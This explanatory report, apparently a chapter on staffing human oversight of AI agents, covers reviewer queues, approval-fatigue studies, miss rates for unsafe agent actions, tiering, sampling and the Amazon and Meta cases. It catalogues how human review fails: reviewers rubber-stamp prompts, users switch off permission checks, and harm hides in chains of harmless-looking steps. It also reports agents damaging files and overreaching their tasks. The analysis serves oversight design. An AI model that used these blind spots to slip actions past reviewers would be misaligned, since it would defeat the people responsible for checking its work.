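With three-minute reviews, the waits are as follows.

| Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | about 5 hours |

At 80% utilisation, the reviewer has one minute in five to work off a backlog, and at 95% she has one in twenty. The average wait grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%. Individual requests can wait far longer than the average. At 80%, about one request in nine waits more than half an hour, and at 95%, more than half do.

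The formula assumes that one reviewer handles requests in the order they arrive, that requests arrive independently and at random at a steady average rate, and that nobody withdraws one. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that the queue has been running long enough for the average wait to stabilize. If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long.

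Having reviewers share a queue makes a bigger difference. In the example, high-stakes actions require 25 reviewers. If any of them could take any request, the average wait would be under ten seconds at 80% utilisation and under two minutes at 95%. A large pool of interchangeable reviewers can therefore safely be busier than one specialist. The single-reviewer figures apply best to a specialist such as the only employee who can judge a payment to a foreign supplier.

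Agents also tend to break the assumption that cases arrive independently, which makes waits longer. Copies of one agent meet the same problem at the same moment, as the six invoice agents did when the supplier renumbered its bills. If 500 unusual invoices reach the queue at once, 25 reviewers need an hour to clear them, even if all 25 were idle when the invoices arrived. Agents that run overnight can leave a similar backlog for the morning.

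A long queue also puts pressure on the reviewer, because a business team is waiting for each answer. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, earlier research is inconclusive on whether time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Even if it doesn't, a reviewer can still shorten the queue by looking less carefully.

### What users do when an agent keeps asking

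The headcount formula counts a review as done when somebody clicks "approve". The largest body of data on how people use that button comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until recently asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks something or has to stop.)

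Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder read the same figures more skeptically, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

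The data don't show which reading is right. Someone who runs 750 sessions in about five months is an unusually heavy user and may have worked this way from the start. Users also don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rates come from one product and mostly from programmers, who can often undo a bad change.

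Anthropic also reported that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, which would save reviewers some work. But in *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3%). Companies would be unwise to cut reviewers on the assumption that agents will ask for help when they need it.

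Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't by itself show inattention. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when asked about the whole job. A company could get more from its reviewers by asking them fewer questions, each covering more of the work.

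Many users stop answering permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage that agents had done to files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the request (a few reports fall into both groups). For instance, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what is in the script. Because the sample includes only cases where damage occurred, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

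### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Measuring how carefully people review an agent's requests requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

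Anthropic published this result to promote an automated check that replaces human approval, so it benefited from a low human score. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Fatigue seems to explain the decline over a session, but the testers who got through fifty prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even so, the human score of 13.6% is so low that professional reviewers could do several times better and still miss a great deal.

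People approve fewer unsafe actions when the prompt gives them more information, but they take longer to decide. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny twelve actions each, half of them unsafe. Each of four groups of twenty saw a different screen. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description, approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3% and took 23 seconds. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds.

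The fourth screen gave the same facts as the log but combined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do. Volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe actions and took 33 seconds. The advantage over the log may be chance, since the margin of error includes zero difference and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The gain from the bare prompt to the full log is larger, and approvals of legitimate actions fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 87.5%. Improving screens may therefore be cheaper than adding reviewers, although each decision takes more than twice as long.

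*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a similar rate from a randomised study. When the system asked participants about actions as they came up, they approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the agent's task (40.3%). This part of the analysis was also exploratory.

Finished work is harder to check than a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to do six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time, so asking reviewers whether they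 were sure would not have helped much.

| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command each | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | 20 volunteers | 120 unsafe actions | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 20 volunteers | 120 unsafe actions | 33% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Participants asked at run time | 238 actions beyond the task | 40% |
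| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | 71 hidden defects | 61% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ so much. One difference that probably matters a lot for companies is how often unsafe actions appeared. Half the actions that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to a real approval queue.

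None of the studies tested people whose regular job is to review agents, and there is some reason to expect that such people would do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent where domain experts worked on tasks like their real ones. Many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the answer. But even conscientious reviewers may object less often when objecting takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct errors labelled as an AI system's when the correction took extra effort. A company that requires a long form for each refusal but no form for an approval should expect more approvals.

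Dissanayake and colleagues' results also suggest hiring reviewers for their knowledge of the work rather than their experience with AI agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. By the same reasoning, people who know accounts payable should review payments, even if they have rarely used an agent. The company should also watch whether they lose that knowledge after years of only checking.

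Feedback may also help. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though practice could explain part of the gain. A visible failure seemed to make them alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that it is better to plant known errors in the queue regularly than once a year for an audit.

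In the headcount example, suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 high-stakes actions are bad. At the miss rates above, reviewers like Anthropic's testers would miss about 17 of them, volunteers with a bare prompt 11, and volunteers with a full log six or seven. The company would report the same oversight headcount in all three cases.

The example's three minutes per review could also be far too long or far too short. Volunteers needed much less time to read a log and decide. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so five more minutes would not necessarily have revealed the defect. If the example's high-stakes actions each took 10.8 minutes to review, the company would need 105 people instead of 40.

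### Watching several agents at once

Some oversight staff follow agents as they work and redirect them, instead of taking requests from a queue. Each person can then handle far fewer agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at a time, and individual maximums were generally between three and eight. At one person per three agents, the invented company's 340 agents would need about 113 people, almost three times what the formula gave. The comparison is rough, since developers give their agents new work all day, while a record-changing agent mostly repeats one job.

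Reading speed is one limit on how much a person can oversee. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. One person therefore can't read everything a busy agent writes and has to choose what to read.

Software can help people choose which agents to check. Long and colleagues built a planning tool and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, then had 16 developers do similar sets of tasks with and without them. With the tools, the average peak number of agents per person rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers finished 63% more tickets per minute, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display of an agent's steps helped people locate errors faster and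 feel more confident, but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate.

These results support giving each supervisor more agents with such a dashboard when the job is to track progress, but not when it is to catch mistakes. Before raising the number, a company should plant errors in the agents' work and compare the share that supervisors catch at the old load and the new one.

### How Microsoft avoids most reviews

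The most effective way to save reviewers' time is to give them less to review. Microsoft's IT department sorts the company's internal agents by what they can do, how widely staff can share them and which tool they come from. It then decides which need a person's approval before release.

| Building tool | What people can build | Review |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint agent builder | Knowledge-only agents, which find and present information from a SharePoint site | None |
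| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Knowledge-only agents with more data sources, some from a pre-approved catalogue | None |
| Copilot Studio | Agents that carry out tasks; custom ones can also write data | For custom agents in the company catalogue: security, privacy, accessibility, responsible AI, and a review specific to the building environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | Agents by professional developers, which can act in other systems | The same reviews, for agents in the catalogue or published as Teams apps |

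The department acts on a knowledge-only agent only when somebody asks it to take the agent down. The number of full reviews therefore depends on how many custom agents Microsoft publishes widely, and hardly at all on how many small ones its employees make. Specialists can spend their time on agents such as the employee self-service agent, which answers questions about HR and IT. That agent also needed review by European works councils because it can access sensitive personal information.

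Skipping review for knowledge-only agents depends on having already set up permissions and confidentiality labels. Microsoft says these agents' access follows their creators' access, and it relies on those controls to prevent overexposure of data. A company with poorly managed permissions can't safely copy the first two rows of the table. In the healthcare example, a colleague reached patient records through someone else's agent, which only needed to be able to read them.

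Even after sorting, there are too many agents to examine one by one. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* reported in August that Microsoft had hundreds of thousands of them internally. Spending one hour a year on each of 200,000 agents would take about 227 people, each reviewing for four hours a day, 220 days a year. Microsoft instead uses rules, scripts and bulk actions, and ranks agents by their permissions, connections to other systems and patterns of use. Its register flags agents that are ownerless, unused, duplicated or spreading unusually fast. Cowork, a new agent, became the most widely used in the company within weeks of its release, with 58,000 active users.

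A rule can deal with ten thousand agents in the time a person needs for one, but a mistake in the rule affects all ten thousand. Who writes the rule also matters. Among the first 94 participants analysed in the randomised study of agent overreach, permission rules people had written for themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking them each time. Only 16 people were in the group with rules, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Still, specialists should write bulk rules and test them on past cases first.

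### What tiers and samples miss

Sampling is good at finding common failures but can easily miss rare ones, which might be the expensive ones. If one in a hundred of the example's 60,000 daily record changes is wrong, a random 1% sample will contain about six errors, and reviewers will very probably notice a problem that day. If only ten of the 60,000 are wrong, the sample has about a 10% chance of including even one.

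A sample with no detected errors can also leave many bad changes undiscovered. Suppose reviewers check 600 of a day's 60,000 changes and find nothing wrong. Even if they never miss an error, the day's changes could still include up to about 300 bad ones, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they catch only two-thirds of the errors in the changes they check, that figure rises to about 450. When reviewers check changes after the agent has acted, they are too late to prevent the failures they find, though they can prevent later ones.

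A reviewer can also examine the action that matters and still approve it, because the harm lies in a combination of steps. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction. Their improved screen helped with many such cases, but when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the group of volunteers with that screen and the group with the plain log each approved 7 of 30.

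The manufacturer's duplicate payments were similar. A random 1% check of that night's payments would have had about a three-in-four chance of including at least one of the 140 duplicates. But a reviewer who saw one duplicate without the others would probably have released it, so a larger sample would have helped less than the nightly cap.

Tiering depends on putting each agent in the right tier. Suppose three of the 300 record-changing agents can alter suppliers' bank details. Together they take 600 actions a day. Reviewers should check all 600 but see only about six. Moving the three agents to the high-stakes tier would add almost 30 hours of review a day, enough work for between seven and eight people. The team that proposed the agents wants them running, and the manager who pays for the reviewers would rather not hire, so both have a reason to accept the lower tier.

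An agent can also outgrow a tier that was right at launch. This happens when its owner gives it another permission, its creator moves to a job with wider access, or the number of people who depend on it grows from five to five thousand. Putting an agent in too high a tier also causes problems. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners and proposed that a mismatch between an agent's authority and its oversight leads to either serious risk or needless friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, but the headcount example shows the friction, because a harmless agent in the high-stakes tier takes up hours that a dangerous one needs.

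The oversight team should therefore assign each agent's tier itself, and begin every re-approval by checking whether the agent still belongs there. It should also review a random sample of agents from the tier that nobody normally reviews. One full-time reviewer could spend an hour on each of 200 such agents in a quarter. If ten of them turned out to write data or reach confidential records, the company would know that roughly one in twenty of the agents it had classed as harmless was in the wrong tier.

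## Deployment speed against oversight headcount

Even with well-chosen tiers, a company that keeps adding agents will eventually have more agent work than its reviewers can check. It can then slow its agents down, hire reviewers, review a smaller share of the work, or have software do some of the reviewing. The person who chooses among these options rarely bears all of the downsides.

If the manufacturer postpones its next agent, clerks in the department that wanted it go on doing the work by hand. If it hires more reviewers, the expense falls on whoever employs them, and the department still waits because reviewers take months to find and train. The harm from reviewing less comes later and falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, such as the engineers on call at night or a supplier whose payment goes astray. Automated review is cheap once it is running, but its mistakes harm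 the same people, who may wrongly believe that a person checked the work.

### When another reviewer pays for itself

An invented example shows how to compare the cost of a reviewer with the cost of an incident. A reviewer costs $4,000 a week and checks 40 changes, so each review costs $100. An unreviewed change causes a serious incident once in 2,000 times, and review halves that chance. It therefore takes 4,000 reviews to prevent one incident, at a cost of $400,000, and hiring pays if an incident costs more than that. In general:

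*break-even cost of an incident = cost per review ÷ (chance of an incident × share of incidents that review prevents)*

In fifty working weeks, this reviewer checks 2,000 changes and costs $200,000. The company can expect her review to cut serious incidents in those changes from one a year to one every two years. This estimate depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Break-even cost of an incident |
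|---|---|
| None | $400,000 |
| Review prevents 14% of incidents | about $1.4 million |
| One unreviewed change in 10,000 causes an incident | $2 million |
| The reviewer checks 80 changes a week, just as well | $200,000 |
| The reviewer checks 80 changes a week but prevents only 25% of incidents | $400,000 |
| Waiting for review costs another $50 per change | $600,000 |

Roughly 14% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. If doubling a reviewer's pace halves her effectiveness, she prevents the same number of incidents for the same wage, although the approval statistics look twice as good.

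An average can also obscure which changes are most worth reviewing. Suppose a tenth of the changes cause half of the incidents. Review then breaks even at a cost per incident of $80,000 for that tenth and $720,000 for the rest. If an incident costs $300,000, a company that looks only at the average will not hire reviewers, although reviewing the risky tenth would pay for itself almost four times over.

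Sometimes the company should not make the change. If an incident costs $1 million, an unreviewed change has an expected loss of $500. Review reduces that to $250 but costs $100, so even a reviewed change has to be worth at least $350. Agents produce changes so cheaply that many may be worth less than that.

### Why companies misjudge the inputs

The reviewer's wage is easy to look up, but it leaves out recruitment, training and the other work that an experienced employee gives up to review. The number of changes she checks usually comes from a count of approvals, which includes changes she approved without looking at them.

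The incident rate is harder to estimate because serious incidents are rare. At a true rate of one in 2,000, a company has a 37% chance of seeing no incident in its first 2,000 unreviewed changes. Its managers may conclude that review is unnecessary, even though that record is compatible with a rate as high as one in 670. An incident rate from when people made the changes may not apply to agents, particularly when copies of one agent fail together.

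Hardly any company knows what share of incidents its reviewers prevent. In the studies of reviewers described earlier, people caught between about 14% and 76% of what they should have caught. But some missed errors never cause incidents, because a later test stops them or someone reverses them in time. A company could measure the effect of review directly by leaving a random half of its changes unreviewed. If review halved the incident rate from one in 2,000 changes to one in 4,000, the company would need about 94,000 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hypothetical reviewer would take 47 years to check one half.

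Companies also tend to underestimate the cost of an incident because they count their own losses but not those of customers and suppliers. The average cost depends on a few very large incidents, which a company may not have had yet.

Delays are much easier to see than prevented incidents. The team that wants to launch can name the date it missed and the customers who are waiting. In the example, the reviewer prevents one serious incident every two years, but nobody can say which of the 4,000 changes she checked would have caused it. If she does her job well for a long time, her colleagues may start to doubt that the company needs her.

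Amazon's senior engineers describe a related problem in a memo that Terkowitz (2026) published in October in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They would prefer to judge developers by long-term outcomes, but these arrive late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends, so some teams have counted AI usage or code changes instead. The engineers call these metrics deeply flawed but find that they still correlate well with the results that matter. The memo concerns productivity rather than review, but a reviewer's contribution is even harder to measure because it consists of incidents that did not happen.

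Planted errors help here too, because the company doesn't have to wait for an incident to learn how much reviewers catch. It also helps to record each serious rejection with an estimate of the damage the change could have done. The oversight team and the team that wants to launch should agree on the estimate, because each has a reason to skew it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company that set a target for speed but none for review. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of this mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the product.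 The company put no limit on spending for AI coding tools. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month, but AI use explains only part of the rise. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. They warn that the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

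| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

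The company used three of the four options at once: more people reviewed, they reviewed a smaller share, and software reviewed much of the rest. Combining the figures gives a rough estimate of the effect. The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many had no human review. The number with a written comment rose by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The average reviewer was therefore commenting on about as many pull requests as before and approving many more without comment. To comment on the same share as before, at the same pace per reviewer, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had.

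Careful review did not get faster either. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a reviewer's comment took more than about 63 hours from first change to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered because more of them had no reviewer's comment.

Meanwhile, writing code with an agent had become cheap compared with checking it. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request, excluding the developer's own time. That $19 would pay the hypothetical reviewer for less than twelve minutes of reading.

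He and colleagues describe merge and revert rates as stable, but this is weak evidence that the lost review was not worth much. The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, and it is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient. Reverts, in which someone undoes a merged change, are more informative. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, which the researchers take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts miss unnoticed faults and code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The study has no incident data, so it can't show what share of incidents human review had been preventing.

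The automated reviews may also add less than their 84% coverage suggests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific papers rather than code, found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point in 20.9% of cases, against 3.4% for human reviewers. Criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were correct 82% of the time, so an AI reviewer is a useful addition to a human panel. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms. If code review works similarly, a second automated reviewer would be a poor replacement for a person.

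### From code written to software released

An agent's output has to pass through other stages before anyone can use it, so a company may slow down even if it has enough reviewers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to measure how much of the extra output reaches release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With the full set of tools, coding activity rose by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases by 30%.

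The gap between the 180% rise in coding activity and the 30% rise in releases is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how autonomous agents affected releases, because these agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, coding activity rose by about 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the human work that remains, including review, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows what that implies:

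*output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

Here *A* is the agents' output and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* alone raises final output by 21%, and even unlimited *A* raises it by only 26%. Doubling both *A* and *H* doubles final output. A company in this position gains very little from more agents until it adds people or changes what its people have to do.

Some of those people test the product, polish it or find users for it instead of reviewing. If work piles up at those stages, hiring reviewers won't help much. Demirer advises companies to move resources to bottlenecks late in the process. This advice follows from the model, but the study did not test whether it works.

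The study also casts some doubt on how much harm delay does. New apps became more common in the large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra software that a slow review holds back may therefore be worth less than the average product. That might not apply to companies' internal software, which the data do not cover.

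The two studies are consistent. Pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level in Demirer and colleagues' data, and to 2.09 times at the company with the mandate, which He and colleagues studied. The second study had no release records, so much of that company's gain may also have disappeared between merging and release.

### Amazon's outages in early 2026

In March 2026, Amazon slowed some of its deployments after a series of failures. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that the company's retail website had four highest-severity incidents in one week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and on 5 March many could not check out for about six hours. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, put the losses at 120,000 orders from the first failure and 6.3 million from the second.

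By these figures, even the smaller incident could easily have justified more review. Losing 120,000 orders reaches the invented company's $400,000 break-even if each lost order costs the seller $3.33, although some shoppers presumably came back later.

The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on such changes. Amazon told Fortune that no such rule existed, that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon also said in a public statement that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions.

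| Question | Press reports citing internal documents | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | Yes, to a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025; someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting on the outages | One incident involved an AI tool; the cause was unrelated to AI |
| Is there a new approval rule? | Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | No new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |
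| What was the meeting? | A "deep dive" with mandatory attendance | A routine weekly review |

Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to reconcile with its statement that an engineer followed inaccurate advice an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames its systems for letting that error spread too far. The bad advice started the incident, and weak limits made it worse. An oversight team should look for bad advice as well as bad code, because a check on AI-written code alone would have missed this incident.

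The dispute over the approval rule may be partly about its scope. The Business Insider documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, under which two people must review each change and engineers must document it in an approval tool. A rule like this covers every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so it could exist without the separate rule for AI-assisted work that Amazon denies having. This reading is possible, but nobody outside Amazon can confirm it without the final text. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* both present the senior sign-off as fact, but neither adds independent evidence.

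The documents also suggest that more reviewers would not have prevented the larger outage, because the change that caused it bypassed the formal approval process. The remedy for that is a system that blocks unapproved changes. Amazon would then need enough reviewers to handle the approvals, and requiring two reviewers instead of one roughly doubles the review work for each change.

Meanwhile, Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that they were dealing with more urgent incidents each day as a result, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruption. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a longstanding employee who called the daily workload "untenable".

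The timing does not show that the layoffs caused the outages. According to the internal documents, the trend began in the third quarter of 2025, before the October cuts. Those cuts fell mostly on middle managers, and no public figure shows how many of the people who left had reviewed or maintained the systems that failed. Engineers were also using AI tools more and producing more code. The layoffs could still have made things worse by leaving fewer people to catch mistakes or fix them quickly. To find out, Amazon would have to compare incidents per change before and after the cuts, in teams that lost people and teams that did not.

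### Automated risk review at Meta

Meta has automated much of its risk review for new product features, which people used to carry out. These reviews don't cover agents, but they raise the same question of when software can replace a human check. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which cover issues such as privacy and harm to young users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. People would no longer review every project by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk.

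Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and still relied on human experts for novel or complex ones. If so, this is ordinary tiering, which leaves experts more time for the riskiest launches. Product teams also get an answer without waiting in a queue.

Critics doubted that Meta would maintain the distinction between low and high risk. The documents showed the company considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, which are not obviously low-risk. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that their employer judges them on other things, including how quickly they launch products. In his experience, self-assessments had often become box-ticking exercises. He saw room for some automation but expected the quality of review to suffer if Meta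 took it too far.

Both sides could be right about different launches, and the outcome depends on how often the questionnaire classifies a risky project as low-risk. The team that fills it in wants to launch, so it has the same reason to understate the risk as a team proposing a new agent. If Meta automated 900 of 1,000 reviews and the questionnaire misclassified 2% of those 900, 18 risky features would launch without expert review. Meta could estimate the real number by having assessors re-examine a random sample of automated approvals without knowing the original decision.

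That test requires the company to keep enough assessors. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for some roles. The saving is immediate and certain. If the automated decisions turn out to be worse, users will bear most of the harm, and Meta will have fewer people who could notice the problem.

### Moving engineers at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This added capacity for protective work but slowed product development. Existing engineers know the systems and can start within days, whereas outside hires need months. But reassigned engineers stop building features, so much of the burden falls on product teams and the customers waiting for those features.

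At the hypothetical reviewer's wage, 150 people cost $600,000 a week, or about $31 million a year. Anthropic's engineers probably cost much more, and the revenue from what they would otherwise have built could exceed their pay. The transfer is therefore stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a public promise to take safety seriously, but it doesn't show as clearly that risk fell. Security, reliability and privacy also include a lot of work other than overseeing agents, so adding all 150 people to Anthropic's oversight headcount would be wrong.

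A transfer is also easy to reverse. When a competitor launches something popular, product managers will want their engineers back. A company that wants the change to last should create permanent posts for the protective work and lower its product targets to match.

### Error budgets

In all of these cases, managers had to weigh speed against safety while somebody was waiting to launch. Google uses an error budget to settle much of that question in advance. Its engineers described the budget in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) as a way to end arguments between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers who keep services running.

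The company sets a reliability target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the company accepts. Over four weeks, it comes to about 40 minutes. While some of the budget remains, developers can release as they like. Once it runs out, releases stop, except for urgent and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. A six-hour outage, like Amazon's on 5 March, would use up nearly nine such budgets.

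The rule works well because both sides accept it before they know which side it will hurt. Developers have their own reason to test carefully, since they lose the freedom to release if they don't. Operations staff can't block a launch out of general nervousness while budget remains.

Error budgets suit agents whose mistakes are frequent, small and reversible. For the record-changing agents in the earlier headcount example, a company might allow one wrong change in 1,000. If the agents were exactly at that limit, reviewers who check 600 changes a day would find 12 errors in 20 working days. But unlike a website failure, which is usually obvious, a wrong delivery address may go unnoticed in the database for months. If reviewers miss a third of the errors, they find only eight, and the agents could make 50% more mistakes than allowed before the rule took effect. Careless reviewing therefore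 makes the budget last longer, so the company should estimate the miss rate with planted errors and correct for it.

A rule that takes effect only after a loss is a bad fit for agents that move money or read medical records, because they can do more damage in one night than the company would accept in a year. Counting errors also treats a misspelt street name and a payment to a fraudster as equal. The company could weight errors by the damage they cause, but for some harms, such as leaking patient records, no allowance is acceptable. These agents need hard limits and approval before they act.

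Stopping releases may also not fix the cause of an agent's errors. Google's rule is based on the assumption that most failures come from new releases, so a pause usually makes the service more stable. But an agent can fail without any release, as the invoice agent did when a supplier renumbered its bills. When an agent uses up its error budget, the company should also restrict what the agent may do, for instance by requiring a person to approve each action until the error rate falls. Reviewers then need spare time to handle these approvals. Because an error budget works slowly, someone still needs the authority to stop the agent in an emergency.

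### Whether good oversight speeds deployment

Companies that sell governance software often claim that good oversight makes deployment faster, and many oversight teams use the same argument to win budgets. A company that trusts its controls can approve agents with more confidence and loses less time to incidents. Some evidence supports this. Better assessment could release some of the agents that Reid and colleagues found stuck at the trial stage. Failures can also slow a company down, as when Amazon's reset put engineers on 335 systems through extra checks for three months.

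The invented company makes 40 changes a week, and review prevents half an incident a year. Suppose each incident stops all changes for two weeks. Eighty changes then wait an average of one week each, so review saves 40 weeks of waiting a year. Spread over the year's 2,000 changes, that is 48 minutes of working time per change. Review therefore speeds up deployment overall only if it adds less than 48 minutes to each change. If an incident stops changes for thirteen weeks, the limit rises to about four working days, because more changes wait and each waits longer.

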